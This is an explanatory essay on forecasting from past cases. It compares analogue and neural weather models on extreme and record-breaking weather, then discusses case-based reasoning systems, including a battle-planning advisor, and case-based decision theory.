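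Shifting a forecast's strength also cannot correct an error in its timing. In *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec studied forecasts in places prone to strong winds such as the bora, a violent wind of the Adriatic coast. Analogues improved forecasts of rare events in some cases, especially after a statistical correction that made such forecasts more frequent. The large errors that remained came mainly from brief lulls during windy spells, or from spells that began or ended later than forecast.

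The correction is only as good as the physics model's forecast. If the model forecasts 18 m/s and the storm brings 28 m/s, the shifted members will still be far too low. The slope b comes mostly from ordinary days, so using it in a gale assumes that the same straight line holds there. The shift also leaves the spread of the members unchanged, so the forecast range in a gale is as wide as on the milder days in the library.

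A straight line cannot describe how wind power changes with wind speed. Between 8 and 11 m/s a typical turbine's output more than doubles, but above its rated speed more wind adds no output, and in a severe storm the turbine shuts down. The 2018 abstract therefore calls for calculating the shift with a power curve, which converts wind speed into output.

Hu and Calovi's program can also correct only the ensembles that meet a condition. The example in its documentation is an average above 15 m/s, which would leave the gale in the table uncorrected because its ensemble averages 12.6 m/s before correction. A condition based on today's model forecast would be safer, because the bias does not affect that forecast.

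Another remedy is a better similarity measure. In *Weather Analogs*, a neural network learns to place two forecasts close together when similar weather followed them. At the Pennsylvania site, this changed the average error for wind from −0.26 to +0.08 m/s, and the gains over the standard method were clearest when the physics model had made large errors. The ensemble members are still past measurements, so this version cannot forecast a wind stronger than any on record without a further correction.

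Lengthening the library is hard because weather services keep improving their physics models, and forecasts from an old version may have different errors from today's. Each update therefore changes the mechanism that produces the forecasts. Forecasters can avoid this problem by rerunning the current model for past dates, which takes a lot of computing but has to be done only once for each version.

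### Analogue forecasts that beat a weather centre

Krouma and Messori reported much better results for extremes in *Ensemble forecasts of isolated and compound wind and precipitation extremes in Europe* (2026). They used analogues to forecast strong wind and heavy rain at nine European stations, and their forecasts scored better than those of the European weather centre ECMWF up to ten days ahead.

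They used a *stochastic weather generator*, a program that produces random but realistic sequences of weather. For wind, they summarised the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic and Europe on each day from 1960 to 2022 in 16 numbers. The program finds the 20 days from other years, at about the same season, that best match the starting day, and picks one at random. It then repeats the search from the chosen day until it has a chain of past days as long as the forecast. Averaging the wind measured at the station over those days gives one ensemble member, and 100 chains give the full ensemble. The rain version starts from ECMWF's forecast of the pressure pattern five days ahead, so, like the analogue ensemble, it depends on a physics model.

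For extreme wind, the generator's Brier scores were 62% to 97% lower than ECMWF's three days ahead, depending on the station, and 41% to 90% lower ten days ahead. For extreme rain, they were 40% to 98% lower six to ten days ahead. ECMWF's ensembles often covered too narrow a range of outcomes, and their wind forecasts fell short of the strongest values.

Most of these extremes were well within the record. A wind counted as extreme if it exceeded the station's 95th percentile, which happens about 18 days a year, so a 63-year library contains more than 1,000 such days. Even the top tenth of the extremes, the most severe group scored separately, corresponds to roughly one day in 200, which leaves over 100 precedents. For rain, the threshold was the 95th percentile of wet days, and the library covered only about 20 years. The forecasts were also averages over the whole period of three to ten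 days, which smooths out a storm's peak.

Within this range the generator had the opposite fault to the analogue ensemble. It usually detected coming extremes but overestimated the most intense wind and rain. Krouma and Messori suggest that the overestimate for rain may be due to the randomness of the method and the short archive. They give no cause for wind, but the chaining may contribute. No simulated day can be windier than the station's record, but the program can string together severe days from different years, making a week windier than any that occurred.

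The design of the test probably explains part of the gains over ECMWF. The generator could draw on any year except the one it was forecasting, including later years that a real forecaster would not have had. It also used the station's own measurements, while the ECMWF forecasts, though corrected for bias, were for the nearest point on the model's grid.

*Can Weather Analogues forecast Europe’s Wind and Rainfall Extremes?*, a summary on the European Geosciences Union's blog, recommends using the generators to complement physics models, not replace them. It also warns that ECMWF's short archive contains few suitable analogues for the rarest pressure patterns.

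## Neural weather models and record-breaking weather

Since 2022, technology companies, universities and weather services have built neural networks that forecast global weather. These models beat the best physics models on most standard scores without solving the equations of air flow or searching an archive for similar days. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two approaches. It reports, for example, that GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's physics model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time. The networks do much worse when the weather breaks records.

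### Learning from reconstructed weather

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis* by ECMWF. A weather centre makes a reanalysis by running a physics model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. This reconstructs past weather on a regular grid, including places where nobody took measurements. ERA5 has a value roughly every 28 kilometres, and the networks usually train on about 40 years of it.

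During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict ERA5's state 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 runs.

Few researchers expected neural weather models to work so well. Lorenz had doubted that forecasts from past data alone could be skilful, and van den Dool had estimated that finding a close match would take 10³⁰ years of maps. But a network does not need a close match. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that the networks also work well because a reanalysis leaves out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, where errors grow fastest. The networks can therefore learn how these motions affect large weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of their errors.

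As evidence, Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare versions of Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. The version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, which has to follow faster changes, was skilful for only 2.0 days. Shorter steps also give errors more chances to build up, so this comparison alone can't show that the faster changes caused the gap. The researchers found the same pattern in a simplified model of the atmosphere, where training on every variable at every time step made forecasts of the large-scale variables about seven times worse.

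Critics of neural weather models, including Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, argue that the networks "essentially interpolate between observed historical weather patterns". This is a claim about how the forecasts behave, since the networks don't store past patterns to look up. Strictly, a forecast interpolates if the new case lies inside the region that the past cases span. A weather map has so many variables that almost every new day lies outside that region, so this definition can't separate ordinary days from unprecedented ones. Zhang and colleagues instead treat a case as unprecedented when at least one variable goes beyond its range in the training data.

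### Ordinary days and record days

Zhang's team found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica. They counted any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is much smaller, because a heatwave that covers many cells for several days is counted many times. Even so, only about one in 1,100 temperatures in the test was a heat record, which is too few to have much effect on an average over all days.

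The team compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from ECMWF's physics model. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. For record-breaking cases alone, HRES was more accurate than all three networks on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, when tropical Pacific conditions were quite different, and across seasons and climate zones.

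The networks also generally underestimated how extreme the records were, forecasting heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. The error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that could never forecast beyond the old record would show the same pattern, missing by at least 5 °C when the weather beat the record by 5 °C. Zhang and colleagues describe the networks as having a soft cap of this kind. HRES had nearly the same error for cold records of every size and only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. The analogue ensemble also tends to underestimate strong winds.

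The networks also forecast too few records and tended to err on the same events. Three networks that agree on a mild forecast are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days that turned out extreme rewards forecasters who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose the old record is 31 °C and a sound forecast is 30 °C on each of 90 summer days. The temperature reaches 28 °C on 30 of those days, 30 °C on another 30 and 32 °C on the rest. On the 30 days that beat the old record, the sound forecaster is wrong by 2 °C, while a forecaster who always says 32 °C is exactly right. Over all 90 days, however, the sound forecaster's root mean square error is 1.6 °C and the exaggerator's is 2.6 °C.

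HRES might therefore have done better on records only because it forecasts extremes too readily. Zhang and colleagues tested this. They found that HRES's errors over all days were similar in size to the networks' errors, with no sign of general exaggeration. They also measured *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model that exaggerates extremes gains recall but loses precision. The team raised and lowered each model's forecasts by up to one and a half times their usual variation and recalculated both measures. At the same recall, HRES always had higher precision than GraphCast, so raising GraphCast's forecasts would not have closed the gap.

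The most direct check used only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one followed. Exaggerated forecasts gain no advantage in this test because all false alarms are included. HRES was again more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases.

The reference data may also have biased the comparison. The team scored the networks against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. The operational analysis was slightly milder than ERA5 for the heat and cold records picked from ERA5, which may have made those cases easier for HRES. The team therefore repeated the test with records picked from the operational analysis and scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against it. HRES again outperformed both networks, even though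 the operational GraphCast had trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

Part of the networks' weakness probably comes from being trained to minimize squared error. When several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which is milder than the most extreme of them. This effect should grow with lead time, as the range of possible outcomes widens. But the gap between the networks and HRES was widest in short forecasts, so the networks also seem to extrapolate poorly.

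### Strong storms from somewhere else

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by removing extreme events from the training data. Messori and colleagues describe an early example from 2019, in which a network learned one of Lorenz's three-variable systems almost perfectly from a full set of its states. When the researchers left one part of the attractor out of the training data, the network performed very poorly there.

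Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment with real weather in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Several of them had published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from category 1 to 5 by wind speed. The team trained the network FourCastNet on data without any cyclones of category 3 or above, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they instead removed these storms from only one ocean, either the Atlantic or the Pacific, the network could forecast category 5 storms everywhere, including in that ocean. Sun and colleagues call this *translocation* and argue that it works only between storms with similar dynamics.

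They use the same idea to explain forecasts of the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024, which caused insured losses of about $3 billion. The table gives the peak 12-hour rainfall, averaged across an area 100 kilometres wide around the city. AIFS is ECMWF's neural network.

| Source | Peak rain in 12 hours (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 |
| Highest value for Dubai in ERA5, 1979–2020 | 33 |
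| GraphCast and AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 |
| Fuxi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |
| Fuxi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast far more rain for Dubai than their training data contained for that location. Humidity and northward wind were each high for the area but within their known range. Together they carried more moisture north than on any day in the local record. The training data did contain many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere between 20° and 50° north.

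This rain was beyond the record for a forecaster whose library covered only Dubai. For a network trained on the whole globe, it was a new combination, because the type of storm and the amount of rain were familiar and only the place was new. In the cyclone experiment, a category 5 storm is beyond the record when the library has nothing above category 2, and a new combination when the library has such storms only in another ocean.

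To check that GraphCast had drawn on other regions, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new version still forecast the right pressure and wind pattern for April 2024, but its rain peaked at only slightly above 30 mm. This is good evidence that storms elsewhere affect the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate from Dubai's own milder storms, because the altered data falsely showed strong storms bringing no more than 30 mm. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because the researchers removed the strong storms entirely.

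ECMWF found that its physics model had also forecast the Dubai event quite accurately, so the event does not show a neural network succeeding where a physics model failed.

A model can forecast an extreme storm badly even when its training data include a stronger one. Sun and colleagues took the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute this partly to the scarcity of such storms and partly to blurring. A network that forecasts a small patch of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the rain did not fall and once where it did. A blurred forecast with a lower peak is penalised less, so training favours blurring. Blurring probably explains much of Fuxi's low five-day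 forecast for Dubai, since its one-day forecast exceeded the old local maximum.

Many of the records in Zhang's test are also new combinations. A record for March in one grid cell may be an ordinary temperature for the same cell in May, and few of the 162,751 heat records can have been hotter than everything in 39 years of global data. The networks still did worse than HRES on these cases. Translocation therefore seems to work only in some situations, and the Dubai forecast is not a reason to expect it in general.

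Neural models have similar limits in predicting how storms move. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared forecasts of cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather was better than the physics models overall but worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Reliance on typical behaviour can also help, as with a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022. According to Messori and colleagues, temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, the networks predicted the front's timing and location better than the physics models, which moved it too slowly, but they did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The meteorologists who studied the event suggest that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move.

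### Newer networks and the cyclones of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested networks that give a single forecast. Developers have since built probabilistic networks that produce ensembles. These are usually trained to produce a good spread of outcomes rather than a good average, so their forecasts are much less blurred.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three neural weather models with ECMWF's physics ensemble on tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* For each storm, they turned each ensemble's forecast positions into a probability map and scored the probability density at the storm's actual position. On the storms of 2021 to 2023, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the physics ensemble in 68% of 106 cases. In 2025, FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, beat it on about 90% of 41 storms, and an operational version of GenCast beat it on 78%.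 FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind.

The networks still underestimated peak winds in short and medium-range forecasts, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. This is partly because their training data, ERA5, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak. FGN and GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. The relationship between wind and pressure was realistic, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

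These results are evidence against the broad claim that neural networks fail at extremes. They are weaker evidence about records, because hurricane-strength storms occur every year and the training data contain hundreds of them. Chalumeau and colleagues also chose storms known to have formed, so their test can't measure how often a model forecasts cyclones that never form. They mention another benchmark in which a US physics ensemble beat several AI ensembles on cyclone tracks, though that benchmark used different models, seasons and scores.

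If the library's storms are too weak, one remedy is to add better records of storms. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a network called WeatherNext Cyclones on the usual global data and a database of the position, size and maximum wind of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the global data. The network learned to forecast the weather and each cyclone's properties together.

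For storms in 2023 and 2024, the network's average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its wind forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots (1.9 m/s) more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised US physics model for cyclones with a much finer grid. The team calls each gain comparable to a decade of progress with physics models. The network also raised a standard score for forecasts of *rapid intensification*, a rise in wind of at least 30 knots within a day, from just under 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. The US National Hurricane Center began using the forecasts during the 2025 season.

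Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. That conclusion is fair for events with thousands of recorded examples. The added cyclones correct training data in which storms were too weak, but a storm stronger than all of them would still be outside the record. Physics models also still contribute. Adding the network to the Hurricane Center's usual blend of models improved wind forecasts by 5% to 14%, and the existing blend was better than the network alone at long lead times.

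There is little evidence on how well newer networks forecast record-breaking weather. Messori and colleagues searched the literature at the end of October 2026 and found that nearly all tests on such weather used the older, single-forecast networks. The promising studies of newer networks came mostly from the networks' developers and did not examine records systematically. In one of these studies, on the exceptional heatwave of June 2023 in northern China, a probabilistic network scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the average forecast from each was too cool in the north-east. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic networks to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same ERA5 data as the older networks.

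### Adding physics and invented storms

Networks are better at forecasting where a storm will go, and physics models are usually better at how strong it will be. Some researchers therefore combine them. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, did this at ECMWF. A network first forecasts the weather for 15 days. The physics model then makes its own forecast, and at every step the program pulls its largest patterns, those more than about 2,000 kilometres across, towards the network's:

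change in the large-scale state = change from the physics + (network's value − physics model's value) / 12 hours

If the network's temperature over a large region is 1.2 °C higher than the physics model's, the nudge warms the physics model by 0.1 °C an hour. The physics model computes smaller features, such as the core of a cyclone, from its equations alone.

The team ran 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026. The table shows the results for tropical cyclones. The track gains apply to forecasts about three to six days ahead, and to a slightly wider range for the network.

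| Ensemble | Gain in track forecasts over the physics ensemble | Underestimate of peak wind |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | none | 10–15 knots |
| Neural network | 12–36 hours | 23–30 knots |
| Hybrid | 12–24 hours | 10–15 knots |

The hybrid keeps most of the network's advantage in forecasting storm tracks without weakening the storms any further. The team did not test it on record-breaking weather. If the network's forecast of the large-scale pattern behind an unprecedented heatwave is too mild, the nudge will pull the physics model towards the same error.

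A different hybrid improved forecasts of the extreme floods of July 2023 in northern China. In a study that Messori and colleagues cite, researchers ran a regional physics model and used Pangu-Weather instead of the US global physics model to supply the weather at the region's edges. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from three days ahead to 8.5. Across the 73 studies, methods that combine a network with a physics model gave some of the largest and most consistent gains, though most of those studies correct a physics forecast for ordinary extremes.

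Other researchers try to fill gaps in the historical record with generated storms. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on 268 rainstorms in south-east Texas. It takes the first hours of a real storm, plus a requested duration and intensity, and generates different ways the storm could have continued.

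The team checked how many of the most severe 2% of a set of real storms had a close counterpart in a catalogue of 6,000 generated storms. The generated catalogue had counterparts for 45%, compared with 33% for an equally large catalogue of real storms. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two catalogues did about equally well. An established method, which moves observed storms to new locations, had counterparts for only 3%.

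In a harder test, the team removed from the training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. For a typical removed storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak intensity. From one hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced 64 continuations that lasted between 32 and 96 hours, and the real record lasts 71 hours. These results suggest that StormGen can go somewhat beyond its training data, whereas FourCastNet failed with category 5 cyclones. However, the team had instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, and a forecaster watching Harvey's first hour of rain would not have known to do that. Tsao and colleagues intend the storms for testing flood defences and advise planners to treat them as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

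In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from an ordinary hurricane and search for the small change in the weather two days earlier that would have made it a disaster. (A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) They used NeuralGCM, a model that solves the equations of large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022, but in the altered forecast it turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, more than 20 below Sandy's (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This figure is uncertain because the grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

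This method gives no probabilities. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to the starting weather, none produced anything like the altered storm, which suggests such a storm was very unlikely.

They propose training neural networks on such storms. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest training on record-breaking events from physics simulations, which can produce events more extreme than any in the archive. The network would then interpolate among simulated extremes, and its forecasts of records would be only as good as the physics model that produced those extremes. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested.

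## Case-based reasoning and the battle with no precedent

When the weather is unprecedented, forecasters can still use the equations of air flow. Nobody has equations that predict a land battle nearly as reliably, so military planners draw more on earlier battles. Case-based reasoning, which adapts old solutions to new problems, suits fields like this, where people have plenty of experience but little dependable theory.

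Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale on how a reminder of an earlier event helps people make sense of a new one. According to Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, the first such system was arguably CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner developed in Schank's group. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a doctor whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks ago, and who starts from the earlier diagnosis. They add that the reminder should come from the patient's symptoms, not from something like hair colour.

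### Four steps and two assumptions

Aamodt and Plaza divide the work into four steps, which became the field's standard description.

1. *Retrieve* the stored case most like the new problem.
2. *Reuse* its solution, changing it where the two problems differ.
3. *Revise* the result after testing it or asking an expert.
4. *Retain* the new problem and its solution as another case.

CHEF, a program by Kristian Hammond that invented recipes, went through all four when it had to make a strawberry soufflé. It retrieved a recipe for vanilla soufflé and added strawberries, and the soufflé did not rise. The program traced the failure to juice from the pulped fruit, which made too much liquid for the leavening, and repaired the recipe by pouring the juice off. It then stored the case under soufflés with fruit, so that the next request for one would bring up the warning before cooking began. Strawberries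 and soufflés were both familiar to the program, but the combination was new, and CHEF found the problem only after the soufflé failed.

Analogue forecasting mostly stops after the second step, reuse, which usually means averaging the outcomes. The shift that NCAR's researchers add to their wind ensembles is a simple kind of adaptation.

Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, says case-based reasoning rests on two assumptions, that similar problems have similar solutions and that types of problem tend to recur. The first fails when the mechanism behind the outcomes has changed, and the second fails when nothing like the situation has occurred before. Leake argues that case-based reasoning can still help with quite unfamiliar problems, but that it then requires something more creative than simple reuse. For example, a two-year-old who picks the turning that led to a doughnut yesterday is only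 repeating a plan, but commentators in the 1990s who applied the lessons of Vietnam to Bosnia first had to work out whether those lessons were relevant.

The second assumption also supports a practical advantage of the method. Leake points out that a developer can start with a few "seed cases" and add others when the library proves too small, because the system only has to handle problems that actually come up. This is sensible for a bank that assesses loans every day, but an army facing a new weapon gets the missing case only after the first battle against it.

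### A library of battles

Battle Planner, which Goodman described in 1989, was a case-based system for land warfare from the company Cognitive Systems. A student commander entered a situation and a proposed plan. The program retrieved the best-matching battles in which someone had used a similar plan, and divided them into successes and failures. The student could read the failures for warnings, repair the plan and try again. He could also change one detail at a time and see how the numbers of wins and losses changed, which gave him a rough idea of which details mattered most. The program left the forecast to him, though a list of four wins and one loss is close to a forecast.

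Riesbeck's *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems* gives a fuller account of a battlefield advisor that the same company demonstrated in about 1988, apparently the forerunner of Battle Planner. The details below describe the advisor, and Battle Planner may have differed in some of them.

The company filled the library from an existing database of battles, compiled for the Quantified Judgement Model, a set of formulas that the US military historian Trevor Dupuy developed to analyse combat. Each case had input fields describing the situation before the fighting and output fields recording what the two sides did and how the battle ended. To use the advisor, an officer filled in the input fields for the battle he was planning, on a screen that looked like a standard intelligence form.

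The similarity measure had three parts. First, each field had a level of importance. The ratio of the two sides' strengths, for instance, counted for more than their absolute sizes, because neither army's size predicts much without the other's. Second, the values within a field were grouped, so that a prepared defence was closer to a fortified one than to a hasty one. Third, some fields, including the strength ratio, were calculated from others.

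Experts found it hard to set the levels of importance. The program could propose its own by checking which fields had similar values in battles that ended similarly, and Riesbeck usually advised leaving those alone. The groupings and calculated fields, which rely on an expert's understanding of how battles work, were the more robust part of the measure.

The advisor then displayed the five best matches beside the planned battle. Riesbeck reports no accuracy figure and no test on battles outside the library, so his paper shows how such a system works but not how well it predicts.

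### When the weapon is new

Riesbeck contrasts the advisor with an ordinary database, which returns only records that meet the user's conditions. He counts best-match retrieval as an advantage because the user doesn't have to know what is in the library. It is also a danger when a battle has no precedent. An officer who searches an ordinary database for battles in which the defender had armed drones gets an empty list if there are none, which is a clear warning. The advisor always had five battles to display, and Riesbeck describes no minimum similarity that a battle had to reach.

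A new weapon may change the result very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the similarity measure gives 4 points for the strength ratio, 3 for the type of defence and 3 for the ground, with half points for a near match, and divides the total by 10. The officer plans to attack a prepared defence on open ground with three times the defender's strength. The defender has armed drones, so he adds a field for them and makes it worth 10 points, as much as the other three fields combined. The total is now divided by 20.

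| Past battle | Strength ratio | Defence | Ground | Similarity | Similarity with drone field | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3:1 | prepared | open | 1.00 | 0.50 | won |
| B | 3:1 | fortified | open | 0.85 | 0.43 | won |
| C | 3:1 | prepared | wooded | 0.70 | 0.35 | won |
| D | 3:1 | hasty | open | 0.70 | 0.35 | won |
| E | 2:1 | prepared | wooded | 0.50 | 0.25 | lost |

No stored battle involved drones, so every similarity falls by half and the order stays the same. The officer sees the same five battles, four of which the attacker won. Weighting the battles by similarity gives the attacker an 87% chance of winning in both columns, because the halving cancels when the program divides by the total similarity. The lower similarities are the only sign that something is wrong.

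The officer also had to know that drones mattered before he could add the field, and without it battle A remains a perfect match. Riesbeck's system grouped values starting from a list of those already in the library, so a new weapon or doctrine had no place in the grouping until an expert made one.

Some changes in warfare affect every battle after a certain date, and Dupuy's formulas allowed for one. Lawrence (1996) explains in *How Attrition is Calculated in the QJM vs the TNDM* that the Quantified Judgement Model used one method to calculate casualties in battles before 1900 and another for later battles. If the way casualties occurred changed that much, a battle of 1863 and one of 1943 could match in strength ratio, defence and ground and still be poor analogues for each other. Once historians have recognised such a break, an expert can add the date to the similarity measure, but when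 the break happens, the case library holds no battles from the new period.

### Adding up instead of averaging

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice on past cases that handles poor matches differently. In the standard theory, expected utility, a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and gives each a probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler start with neither, which suits situations where nobody can make such a list. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose instead that a person judges an act by how it turned out in similar cases:

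value of an act = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

The sum covers only the past cases in which someone chose that act, where sᵢ is the similarity of case i to the present problem and uᵢ is the payoff that followed. The decision-maker picks the act with the highest value.

This is the numerator of the weighted average from the estate agent's example, without the division by total similarity. Suppose an act has three past cases, each with a payoff of 5. If each has a similarity of 0.2 to the present problem, the value is 3 × 0.2 × 5 = 3. If the problem is so unfamiliar that each similarity is 0.01, the value is 0.15. The weighted average is 5 in both situations.

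| Past cases | Similarity of each | Payoff of each | Sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Averaging therefore removes the sign that nothing fits, which the sum preserves. But the last row shows why the sum alone isn't enough, because sixty cases that hardly resemble the present one add up to as much as three that resemble it a little. In a large library, the sum can look adequate even when the closest case is a poor match, so a forecaster also needs to know how similar that case is.

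The theory gives an act that nobody has tried a value of zero, because there are no cases to add up. Whether a decision-maker tries it depends on their *aspiration level*, the result they would regard as good enough, because the theory measures payoffs from that level. If the aspiration level is 4, a result of 5 counts as +1, and the decision-maker prefers a familiar act with such results to any untried one. If the level is 6, the same result counts as −1, and they prefer the untried act. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) describes how, once some acts reach the aspiration level, the decision-maker chooses only among them and doesn't experiment with the rest.

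The decision-maker can therefore repeat a familiar act even when the new problem barely resembles past ones. With the aspiration level of 4 and three past results of 5, the act is worth 0.6 at a similarity of 0.2 and 0.03 at a similarity of 0.01. Both values are above zero, so the decision-maker repeats the act in either case. If the new problem is equally remote from every stored case, the values of all the familiar acts shrink in proportion and their order stays the same, so the novelty does not change which of them is chosen. The fall from 0.6 to 0.03 matters only to someone who compares the value with something that does not shrink along with it, such as a fixed minimum or an estimate from another method.

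In *Act Similarity in CBDT*, Gilboa and Schmeidler also object to their own use of zero as the value of an untried act. They describe a woman choosing between two houses, one in a neighbourhood she knows and one in a neighbourhood she doesn't. Neither house has a record, so both get zero, and the theory implausibly makes her equally likely to buy either. Likewise, it would have a buyer of new products ignore what he knows about their makers. They propose measuring similarity between acts as well as between problems, so that experience with one act carries over to others like it. This brings back the risk of relying on a misleading analogue. A commander with no record of drone attacks might borrow the record of artillery or of manned aircraft, and his forecast would depend on which one he thought drones resembled.

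Gilboa and Schmeidler studied the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. They proved that if he keeps adjusting his aspiration level by a certain rule, he eventually chooses only machines with the highest expected payoff. The rule is "realistic" because it almost always moves the level to an average of its old value and the best average result so far. If the level is 6 and the best machine has averaged 4, a plain average takes it to 5. The rule is also "ambitious" because, occasionally but without end, it sets the level a fixed amount above the best average, which sends the gambler back to machines he had neglected. The proof depends on Leake's second assumption in its strongest form, because the gambler faces the same machines forever, whereas a commander can fight the first drone battle only once.

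Some evidence suggests that people choose in this way. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, fitted the theory to experiments on a game in which two players each gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The theory matched the rise and fall of cooperation over repeated rounds better than the existing statistical model. The players' estimated aspiration level lay between the payoff for mutual betrayal and the payoff for mutual cooperation. But the players played the same game repeatedly, so the result supports the theory as an account of learning from repetition and is much weaker evidence about how people act in a situation they have never faced.

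### Adapting the old case

Researchers in case-based reasoning can reply that a good system adapts the retrieved solution to the new problem, and that the method was never meant to copy old answers. Aamodt and Plaza list the ability to adapt solutions among the features that distinguish typical case-based reasoning from simpler methods that only look up the nearest example.

PLEXUS, a program that planned subway journeys, had a case from the San Francisco area, where passengers buy tickets from a machine. When it found no machine in New York, it searched for another way to achieve the same purpose. It retrieved the example of buying a cinema ticket from a cashier, and replaced the ticket with a token. The adaptation worked because the program had general knowledge about what tickets and cashiers are for.

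CASEY, which Phyllis Koton developed at MIT, diagnosed heart patients by using a causal model of heart failure to adapt earlier patients' diagnoses. One new patient resembled a stored patient but also had calcified heart valves and fainted on exertion. CASEY used the causal model to work out what these differences implied and added another valve disease to the diagnosis. Its diagnoses were as accurate as those the causal model produced from scratch, and when a similar case was available, it reached them several orders of magnitude more efficiently.

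In CASEY, the stored cases saved computing, and the causal model let the system handle differences between old cases and new ones. Leake sees a problem here for the whole field. Developers often choose case-based reasoning because they have no good theory of the subject, but the rules for adapting cases require one. He calls adaptation a central open challenge and notes that many systems left it out, retrieving cases and relying on the user to adapt them. Battle Planner worked this way. If its user knew from trials how far the enemy's drones could see and how many vehicles they could destroy in an hour, he could correct the figure of four wins out of five, but he would be relying on the trials rather than the case library.

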